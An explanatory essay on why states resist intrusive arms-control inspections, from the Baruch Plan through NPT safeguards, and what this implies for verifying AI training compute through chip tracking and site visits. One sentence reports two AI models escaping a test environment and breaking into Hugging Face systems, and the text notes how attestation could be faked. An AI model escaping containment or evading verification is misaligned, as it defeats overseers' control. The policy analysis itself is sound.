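# Why States Refuse Intrusive Inspections, and What This Means for Verifying AI Compute

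## What inspections ask a state to reveal, and what AI compute verification is

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, keep, test or deploy. Verification means judging whether a party is keeping such an agreement, based on what the party declares, what others can monitor from a distance, and what inspectors find on site. Inspection is usually the most informative of these methods and the least welcome. Since 1946 governments have argued over who may enter whose laboratories, factories and military bases, and many agreements have ended up with weak inspections or none. The same dispute has begun over artificial intelligence, because researchers have proposed that states check one another's use of the computing power that AI systems depend on.

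### From declaration to response

Inspections differ from one agreement to the next, but most agreements that have inspectors follow roughly the same sequence. Suppose a treaty bans a poison gas, and one ingredient of the gas is also used to make ink.

The sequence starts with a declaration, a party's formal statement of the sites, equipment or activities that the agreement covers. In this example, the party would list the plants that make the ingredient, the tonnage and perhaps the buyers. The declaration is itself a disclosure, sometimes the largest in the process. Without it, inspectors would have nothing to compare their findings with.

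In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared plant, either on a schedule or at random, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. They read production logs, measure tanks, take samples and check whether the material that went in matches the material that came out. This method is good at catching false records at a declared plant but nearly useless for finding an undeclared one.

Some agreements therefore also allow challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation, whether or not the site has been declared. The suspicion often comes from national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and intelligence a state uses to watch others without entering their territory. A challenge also has a drawback for the accuser, because naming a particular building reveals a good deal about what the accuser's satellites and informants can see.

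A challenge inspection may also bring inspectors to a place that has nothing to do with poison gas, such as a missile factory, where the owner will want to hide the missiles. The usual answer is managed access, which lets the inspected party cover equipment, switch off screens, close some rooms or restrict what a sample may be tested for, as long as it still shows by some other means that it complies. Negotiators have spent years on the question of how much a party can be allowed to hide before the visit stops proving anything.

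Inspectors normally report facts, and the member states or a governing council then judge what those facts mean. A two per cent shortfall in a tank may be due to theft, diversion to a weapons programme or a bad gauge. The response comes last and can be a request for an explanation, sanctions, a referral to the UN Security Council, or nothing. A government has less reason to admit inspectors if it expects a biased judgment, or expects no response when its rival cheats.

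### Why an inspector always learns more than the answer

An inspector has to determine whether a party complies, a yes-or-no question whose answer carries at most one bit of information. But nobody can observe compliance directly, so inspectors infer it from tanks, logs, floor plans and staff. To confirm that the ink plant made 400 tonnes of its product and diverted none, they need to know its capacity, yield and customers, which a competitor would pay to learn. To confirm that a hall contains no missiles, they have to look at what is in it.

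Collateral information is anything an inspector learns beyond whether the party complies. Some of it is military, and some falls under commercial secrecy, a firm's interest in keeping its processes, capacities and plans from competitors. Treaty texts call this commercial material confidential business information or confidential proprietary information.

Weapons scientists have worked for decades on instruments that give inspectors a yes-or-no answer and nothing else, by measuring an object behind a screen and showing only a green or red light. These instruments greatly reduce the information that leaks, but they do not eliminate the leak. The host must be sure that the instrument stores nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it, so each side wants to build it or take it apart. If the light is red, the host has to explain why, and the explanation may reveal what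 the host hoped to keep private. Inspectors also still travel to the site, where they see the guards, the power lines and the traffic, and they see what has changed when they return the next year.

A government that says an inspection would expose secrets is nearly always right that it would expose something. Cases differ in how much would be exposed, to whom, and whether managed access could protect it. An objection is sound when the secret is real and legitimate and no workable arrangement would protect it while giving inspectors enough information to do their work. It is a pretext when the government would refuse anyway, and one sign of that is the government rejecting arrangements that would meet its stated concern. An objection can be both, because a state that is hiding a violation also has ordinary secrets and will cite those when it objects.

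### Four kinds of refusal

"Refusal" covers several different acts:

1. Rejecting a text, as the United States did in 2001 with a draft protocol for visits to biological facilities.
2. Weakening a text in negotiation, as governments did when they narrowed a 1984 American proposal for short-notice chemical inspections.
3. Never using a right that the text grants, as with the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which no member has ever demanded.
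4. Leaving or suspending the agreement, as the United States and then Russia did with the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights.

Rejection and withdrawal happen in public, on a known date, and the government usually gives a reason. Weakening is harder to trace, since a state can bargain the inspections down, sign what remains and take credit for signing. Non-use is the least clear. A state that is not hostile to inspection may still not demand one because it fears a counter-demand, would have to reveal its sources, or would be embarrassed if the inspection found nothing. The effect on a would-be cheater may be much the same as if the state were hostile.

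### Compute and why anyone would inspect it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run sets them by processing a huge body of text or other data in batches and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Data centres house thousands of these chips, along with cooling equipment and fast links between the chips.

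For ordinary language models there is a standard rule of thumb for the size of a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to produce the model's output and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

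A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a training run must be declared or inspected, or is forbidden. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission. The model in the example would have exceeded that threshold.

A threshold of this kind might be enforceable because reaching it quickly takes a large installation. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run makes use of 40 per cent of that capacity. Ten thousand such chips would finish 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, while a hundred would need about eight years. At more than a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, ten thousand chips draw over ten megawatts, as much as several thousand homes. Substations and cooling plant on that scale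 are hard to hide from satellites, and the largest training runs today are many times bigger than this one.

The supply of chips is also concentrated in a few companies. A handful design the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, so they are easier to track than code, which can be copied in seconds, or researchers, who can change employers.

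The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and it wants an international agreement to prevent this. MIRI's *Summary* of a November 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argues for checking training compute because it is a useful, if imperfect, proxy for what a model can do. The most capable systems tend to be the ones trained at the largest scale. MIRI would prefer to track chips rather than data centres, because many data centres train no AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

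Compute verification means checking claims about where AI chips are, how much they compute and what kind of work they do. The methods range from having inspectors count chips on site to attestation, in which the hardware produces a cryptographically signed report about its own state, location or work. According to MIRI, which cites the START nuclear treaty as a model for site visits, such visits could begin almost immediately with existing technology. It says remote methods need better protection against tampering, since a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake a location. Site visits are therefore the easiest method to start using now, but states have resisted them for eighty years.

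Inspecting compute has several difficulties, most of which MIRI concedes. Most chips that run models can also train them, so inspectors can't tell what chips are for by counting them. The ink ingredient raises the same problem. If inspectors watch only large data centres, a cheater has a reason to spread a training run over many small ones. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The content of a training run (the code, the data, the finished parameters) may also be secret, which makes it very valuable collateral information.

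The narrow supply of chips may not last either. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, remarked on how few H200s China was ordering. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence. Bessent said this was because the Chinese were trying to build their own chip industry, though he said they were "probably many years behind". If they succeed, a system that tracks chips from the factory would need access to Chinese factories too. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. When computing power is rented, an inspector can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it.

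### Where matters stood in December 2026

No international agreement on AI provides for inspections. The closest developments, both from 2026, are an appeal from AI company staff and an agreement between the United States and China to talk.

The appeal "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They are particularly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. OpenAI had recently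 disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

The signers do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause now. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, which is why the signers are interested in a neutral body that could confirm that a slowdown was really happening and hold every company to the same rules. That amounts to a request for verification, but the sentence making that request mentions only "technical and governance tools" and does not specify what an outsider would be allowed to see. The signers also signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers to opening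 a data centre to inspectors.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said that the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations had included the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That week President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The next round was planned for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Associated Press noted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the Chinese foreign ministry's statement was one page long and light on detail.

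The American account was not much more detailed. As Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House described the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and did not define an incident. It also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Xinhua's English reports kept calling it artificial intelligence. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then set a limit on the dialogue, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

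Beijing's public position was different. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss globally applicable rules and standards, according to People's Daily's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not offer to let anyone check compliance with such rules, which would be a much larger commitment than discussing them.

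Public statements in November added little that anyone could verify. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, the talks were still due, and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

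The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). President Trump, meanwhile, rejected global AI regulation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

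The only new commitment concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's report of this doesn't mention a November round of the dialogue or how either side would check the other. Neither government has explained how the commitment will work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

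The incident channel resembles only the first step of a usual verification regime, a declaration. The country that has had the accident decides whether to report it, and the other has no announced right to inspect. The military undertaking would be even harder to verify, because whether a human makes the decision depends on software and procedures inside command systems, which are among the last things either country would show the other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business from Shenzhen is a set of tariff cuts and the trade truce.

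## Soviet refusals of inspection and the test-ban dispute, 1946 to 1963

The United States made the first large proposals for inspection after the Second World War. The Soviet Union turned down three of them: international control of atomic energy in 1946, reconnaissance flights in 1955, and visits to check a nuclear test ban between 1958 and 1963. Soviet leaders usually objected that inspection would be used for espionage. By the 1950s they also wanted to hide that their forces were much weaker than they claimed.

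### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. An American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed that the country give them up and share its knowledge in return for a pact under which nobody would build more. President Truman would not agree without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not make its own. He chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents, to present the plan, and Baruch added compulsory inspection of nuclear sites and sanctions for violators, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office.

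Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed much the same steps in the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and carry out the ban before considering how to check it. Each order favoured the side that proposed it. Baruch's would send inspectors into Soviet laboratories while the United States still had its bombs, whereas Gromyko's would require the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal disingenuous and complained that it obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection".

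Soviet officials worried about how their opposition to inspection looked. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet records, including cables from Stalin's personal papers that the historian Sergey Radchenko obtained. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he let Molotov propose special inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

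The Soviet objection to Baruch's inspections was largely a pretext. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, inspectors would have found it, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The complaint about the American monopoly did have some substance. Soviet delegates argued that the plan delayed the elimination of the bomb until a series of slow conditions had been met, as a paper in the National Library of New Zealand records, and Truman did intend to keep American bombs until controls were in place. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan went no further.

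### The flights Eisenhower proposed

By 1955 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and both it and the United States feared a surprise attack. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The proposal became known as Open Skies, and a 1992 treaty on observation flights has the same name.

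*Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, by the American diplomat Bohlen (1955), records that Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, was "100 percent negative" about the flights that evening. He said they would merely confirm the fragments that both intelligence services already had, and would leave armaments where they were. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime such knowledge would reassure people against surprise attack. But a government's bomber crews would need the same photographs that reassured it. Managed access could not have solved this, because the purpose of the flights was to photograph military sites.

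The Americans did not expect much either. Time's *Ike's Proposal* included one press comment from that summer that called the idea unrealistic, illegal under American law and with no chance of acceptance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* described the aim as bringing "maximum moral pressure" on the Russians. According to a chronology from ICAAD, Washington offered in October to extend the flights to other countries so that they would cover American bases overseas, but the Soviet Union did not accept.

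### What secrecy was worth to Moscow

Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer who worked on Soviet missiles and later moved to the United States, writes in *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass* that his father did not mind overflights in themselves. According to Sergei, Khrushchev feared that the Americans would discover how much weaker the Soviet Union was and attack while they still had the advantage, and he opposed later inspections for the same reason. By Sergei's figures, the Soviet Union had 426 nuclear warheads in 1956, when American nuclear superiority was 10.8 to one.

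Soviet secrecy protected two things, and the first was the location of targets. American planners knew far less about Soviet geography than Soviet planners knew about American geography. Soviet diplomats could subscribe to provincial American newspapers, and a translation of an editorial from the *Des Moines Register* reached Khrushchev's desk the day after publication. The Soviet government, by contrast, kept even foreign news from its own people. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko 2018), a study based on declassified Soviet records, describes how an American magazine article about the hydrogen bomb was classified top secret in Moscow and restricted to 23 leaders. The Americans would have learned much more than the Soviets from a formally equal exchange of flights.

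Secrecy also protected a bluff about the size of the Soviet missile force. Khrushchev boasted that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages when, according to his son, it had no more than half a dozen that could reach America. Asked about this, Khrushchev said the number didn't matter as long as the Americans believed there were enough to strike back. With so few missiles, hiding their number and hiding their locations both helped protect them from a first strike. An attacker who knew the total would realize that it was possible to destroy them all at once, and could hope to do so if it also knew the launch sites.

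Most of this evidence comes from later recollections. Khrushchev's memoirs give the same reason as his son does, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Both accounts come from one family and show Khrushchev as trying to avoid war. Craig and Radchenko's records support this general picture, showing a leader who talked tough about risking war but was privately convinced that a nuclear war must never happen. The secrecy also worked against the Soviet Union. The 1955 refusal convinced Western governments that Moscow must be hiding something very dangerous, as the younger Khrushchev wrote in American Heritage, and the boasting helped the American military get money for more missiles.

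### Why a test ban seemed to need visits

The test-ban talks went further than the earlier ones because at several points the Soviet Union accepted inspection in principle, leaving the two sides to argue over how many inspections to allow. Public alarm about fallout had led the governments to negotiate. In 1954 fallout from Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, and by November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all paused while they negotiated in Geneva. The pause lasted nearly three years. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and the desire to win over world opinion complicated the talks throughout.

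Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva that summer to work out what instruments could detect. Instruments can detect an atmospheric test by its sound waves, its radio signals and the radioactive particles that drift across borders. A well-contained underground test produces little at a distance except a tremor, and earthquakes produce tremors too. An explosion pushes the rock outward on every side, so the first movement at every seismograph is a push. In an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. This difference is plain in a large event, but in a small one the first movement can disappear in background noise, and seismologists then cannot tell whether the tremor came from an explosion or an earthquake.

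The scientists concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Some tremors would remain unexplained, and inspectors would have to visit those sites to look for drilling, disturbed earth or radioactive traces. The report left open who would staff the posts and who would decide that a visit was necessary.

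Tests in Nevada in late 1958 led the US Air Force's detection office to conclude that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, and that the Soviet Union had many more earthquakes of the relevant size. With more ambiguous tremors, more on-site inspections would be needed. When the Americans presented these findings in Geneva in January 1959, the Soviet delegation called them a diversion, and the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, admitted privately that the change would look like a breach of faith. The Soviet scientists were right to dispute the figures. Burr and Montford report that the estimate of Soviet earthquakes was much too high, and that nobody found the error for years because the work was so highly classified.

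### Three visits against seven

At first the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the parties instead agree on a fixed number of visits a year, which would not need a vote. He wrote that the number need not be large, because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year without a veto, while the Americans and British wanted twenty.

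Soviet offers then changed with the political climate. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the middle of Russia, which ruined a summit and confirmed what Moscow had said about American intentions. In 1961 the Soviet Union demanded that the control system be run by a three-member council that could act only if all three agreed. In a message published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, American officials called some of the other Soviet terms "tantamount to self-inspection". The Soviet Union resumed testing in September, and in November it withdrew its offer of inspection visits altogether, saying that the West wanted the visits only as a way to send in "NATO spies", according to a chronology in Time.

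In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev again offered two or three visits, saying that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had called two to four enough. Dean denied this, and Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, down from an earlier twelve to twenty. Kennedy added that he did not fully understand why visits were so difficult for Moscow. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, and Kennedy had authorised their chief negotiator to settle for five. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single visit to his offer. In April newspapers reported another Western idea, about thirty visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

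Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number of yearly inspections, three or seven, came from a technical expert. Some arithmetic shows why no expert could have supplied the right number. The Americans arrived at twenty by proposing to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. Suppose a cheater carries out five secret tests, each producing one such tremor, and inspectors choose which tremors to visit at random. If they visit v of n tremors, the chance that they visit the site of at least one test is about 1 − (1 − v/n)⁵.

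| Visits a year | If there are 100 unidentified tremors | If there are 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 92% |
| 7 | 30% | 53% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |

With three visits a year, halving the number of suspicious tremors would raise the chance of catching a test almost as much as increasing the quota to seven. In 1962 Project VELA, an American research programme on detection, did find fewer Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than earlier estimates had assumed. Inspectors would also do better than chance, because they could use intelligence to choose where to go. But a visit might find nothing, and in 1959 Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought the probability of a successful inspection was very small. Even a perfect estimate of the risk of being caught would not show whether 14 per cent, or 30, is enough to deter a government from cheating. The Office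 of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many visits the United States needed.

The two sides had yet to agree on how inspections would work, as well as how many to allow, and Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have saved the treaty.

### Evasion and the standard of proof

American opponents of a ban also argued that a determined cheater could hide a test. They most often discussed decoupling, in which the tester sets off the bomb inside a very large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. The physics was sound. Hans Bethe, a leading scientific supporter of a ban, accepted it, and Soviet scientists conceded it in private while denying it in public. It was much less certain that anyone could do it in practice. Robert Bacher, a Caltech scientist who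 led a government review in 1959, was sceptical because of the amount of excavation required.

The number of inspections officials considered sufficient depended on the cheating scenario they had in mind. In June 1959 they were discussing a hundred inspections a year as a number that would very probably catch any violation, but John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that it was not quite enough. In July Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, used the mistaken earthquake figures to argue that inspectors would have to visit the site of every suspicious event above half a kiloton, some 1,715 a year, to have a real chance of catching a series of small tests. Decoupling made detection even harder, because it might make a much larger test look like a small one. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

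Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of verification politics, writes that opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. No verification system can meet that standard, because someone can always imagine a better-hidden test. Some who insisted on it had other reasons for opposing a ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said in April 1963 that American nuclear superiority depended on an energetic test programme, and the physicist Edward Teller, who pressed the evasion argument hardest, wanted to develop new small weapons.

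Supporters replied that a treaty did not have to catch every test. A cheater would have to dig the cavity unnoticed, trust a technique that might not work, and risk the consequences of exposure to get the results of a few small explosions. Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, said in 1959 that the president wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". McCone thought this a new concept, though other officials told him that it had been the aim from the start. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, argued that a world in which every country was free to test was more dangerous than undetected cheating. This seems the better argument, since it compares the risk of a treaty with the risk of having none, while the opponents expected the treaty to be perfect.

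### A treaty without inspectors

Khrushchev's objection to inspection visits was partly sound. He suspected that the West wanted more than seismic data, and Eisenhower had indeed spoken in private of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. In late 1962 the Soviet authorities had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed military secrets to the Americans and British. The Soviet side also offered sealed automatic seismographs that needed no foreign crew, but the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, would not rely on them because he doubted that they could tell a test from an earthquake on their own. Still, a team examining the site of a tremor a few times a year would have seen far less than a reconnaissance aircraft. When Western negotiators offered safeguards against espionage in July 1963, Khrushchev compared them to a cat promising not to eat mice, which suggests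 that no safeguard would have changed his refusal.

At the same meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three visits. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the American envoy, Averell Harriman, reported that there was "obviously no use arguing" the point and that Washington and London would accept a narrower ban without inspection. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside. Underground tests, the only kind that had seemed to need visits, stayed legal. Fallout from the three countries' tests largely ended, but the arms race continued with underground tests, and the Joint Chiefs made an aggressive underground testing programme a condition of their support for the treaty. It took until 1985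 for a Soviet scientist to tell an American colleague that Moscow would let foreigners set up seismometers around its main test site, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

By 1963 the secret Khrushchev had been protecting was already disappearing. The United States had launched its first successful Corona photographic satellite in the summer of 1960. Schultz writes in *U.S. National Security and the Geopolitical Setting, 1957–1960* that the country's most urgent intelligence need at the time was to find the launch sites of Soviet long-range missiles. Sergei Khrushchev writes that by 1963 his father had several dozen long-range missiles, enough to deter an attack, and no longer minded the Americans knowing.

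Satellites later made it possible to limit weapons inside Soviet territory, which the negotiators of 1963 had been unable to agree on. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither provided for on-site inspections. Each side relied on its own national technical means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that on-site inspections came only with later treaties. Reliance on satellites also influenced what the negotiators chose to limit. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile, and the interim agreement set no limit on warheads.

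## How nuclear inspections were made acceptable to industry, 1967 to 2004

The Soviet Union kept inspectors out of its own territory, but in 1963 it began to support inspections elsewhere. It was mainly worried about West Germany's growing nuclear industry, according to Fischer, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who wrote the agency's history. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and runs checks, called safeguards, that countries are not diverting it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made safeguards compulsory for every member without nuclear weapons and exempted the five states that already had them. West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, so most of the burden would fall on them and their neighbours. They objected that inspectors would carry off industrial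 secrets, and the negotiators found a way to protect most of them.

### Spies in the fuel plant

*Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967) listed the German complaints for the US secretary of state. Several politicians and scientists expected IAEA inspectors from Communist countries to steal nuclear technology. Werner Marx, a Christian Democrat defence expert, feared that Moscow would also hinder West German research by claiming that civilian projects were secretly meant for weapons.

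Fuel manufacturers worried more specifically that an inspector who measured their reactor fuel might learn what adjustments they had made to it. In May 1968 a German foreign ministry official, Rolf Ramisch, told Australian diplomats that even small adjustments could be worth a lot of money over time, according to a cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs (1968). Ramisch's ambassador had called industrial espionage a dead issue, but Ramisch said that German industry disagreed and that some American fuel companies shared its concern.

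The exemption for nuclear-armed states made this worse. The treaty required no inspections of plants owned by French, British and American firms, which competed with German and Japanese ones. Fischer (2007) writes in *Nuclear Safeguards* that the non-nuclear states thought only safeguards on these competitors would "level the playing field".

American officials doubted that espionage was the real reason for West German opposition. Hughes thought the strongest objections were political and military, because many West Germans resented permanent inferiority to Britain and France, and some wanted to keep open the option of a European nuclear force. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American briefing paper, traced all the German problems with the treaty to a reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for good. But the secrets were real, and American manufacturers, who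 had no stake in West German nuclear ambitions, worried about them too. The espionage objection was sound even though it also served as a cover for other motives, and better inspection rules could reduce the risk of espionage.

### The American and British offers

In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear sites, except those of direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Both countries already had nuclear weapons, so inspections there could not uncover a secret effort to acquire them. The offers were meant to show German and Japanese firms that their American and British competitors would have to admit the same inspectors.

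The agency had already tried out its methods in the United States. It arranged to inspect four reactors there in 1962, and in 1967 it sent ten inspectors to a spent-fuel reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York. They accounted for all but 0.3 per cent of the nuclear material, according to Fischer's history.

The formal agreements took about a decade longer. The British one entered into force in 1978 and the American one in 1980. The European Commission (1979) described the British rules as different in form but designed to produce safeguards similar to those in other Community states. The burden was never equal, because each government could exclude sites on security grounds and the agency had little reason to spend a limited budget on countries that could legally build bombs. The Soviet Union made its own offer in 1982, announced by Andrei Gromyko, who had opposed Baruch's inspections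 in 1946.

### Following the material instead of searching the plant

In 1970 the IAEA's governing board set up a committee, open to all members, to write a standard agreement for the treaty's non-nuclear states. Forty-eight countries took part. The United States, the Soviet Union and Canada generally wanted wide access for inspectors, while the industrial states without nuclear weapons wanted narrow and predictable access. A German research centre at Karlsruhe supplied much of the technical approach. The committee finished the agreement, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, in March 1971.

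IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) contains the corrected text. Its main device is to make inspectors follow uranium and plutonium through a plant instead of examining the plant itself. Several of its paragraphs correspond closely to the complaints from industry:

| What a firm feared | Paragraph | What the rule provides |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors roaming the plant | 76(c) | On routine visits they may go only to agreed "strategic points" and read the nuclear records |
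| Exposure of a secret process | 46(b)(iv) | The state may ask for a separate accounting area around that step |
| Blueprints leaving the country | 8 | The agency examines sensitive designs on the state's premises |
| An inspector from a rival country | 9 and 85 | The state may object to any proposed inspector |
| Inspectors passing on what they learn | 5 | The agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets |
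| Disruption of production | 78 to 80, and 87 | Routine visits have an upper limit, and inspectors may not operate equipment |

The IAEA had already promised in earlier rules to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and governments had been able to reject individual inspectors since 1961. The larger change was the use of strategic points, which paragraph 116 defines as places that together give inspectors the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. They include the points where material enters and leaves a process, and places where the agency installs cameras or seals. Paragraph 6 requires the agency to use instruments at these points as far as technology permits, which also reduces the number of inspectors walking around the facility.

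Suppose a fuel manufacturer has a secret method of pressing uranium powder into pellets. The inspectors treat the pressing room as a closed box and calculate:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the room starts with 100 kilograms, receives 1,000, ships 990 and ends with 108, then 2 kilograms are missing. The inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the difference, which they can do without knowing how the press works.

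The method becomes less reliable as plants get bigger. An error of 0.3 per cent in a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year is 24 kilograms, and the agency assumes that a country could make its first bomb with 8 kilograms. Ramisch raised this problem in 1968 and concluded that better "black box" inspection methods were urgently needed.

The limits on inspection effort were also set by formula. For a plant handling uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, above a minimum size, paragraph 80 allows 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 × √E. E is the plant's stock or yearly output, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For uranium of this kind, that is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction. A plant that ships 500 tonnes of 4 per cent uranium a year has an E of about 800, so the agency may spend up to 111 inspector-days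 a year there. Because of the square root, a plant four times as large would get only about 11 more days.

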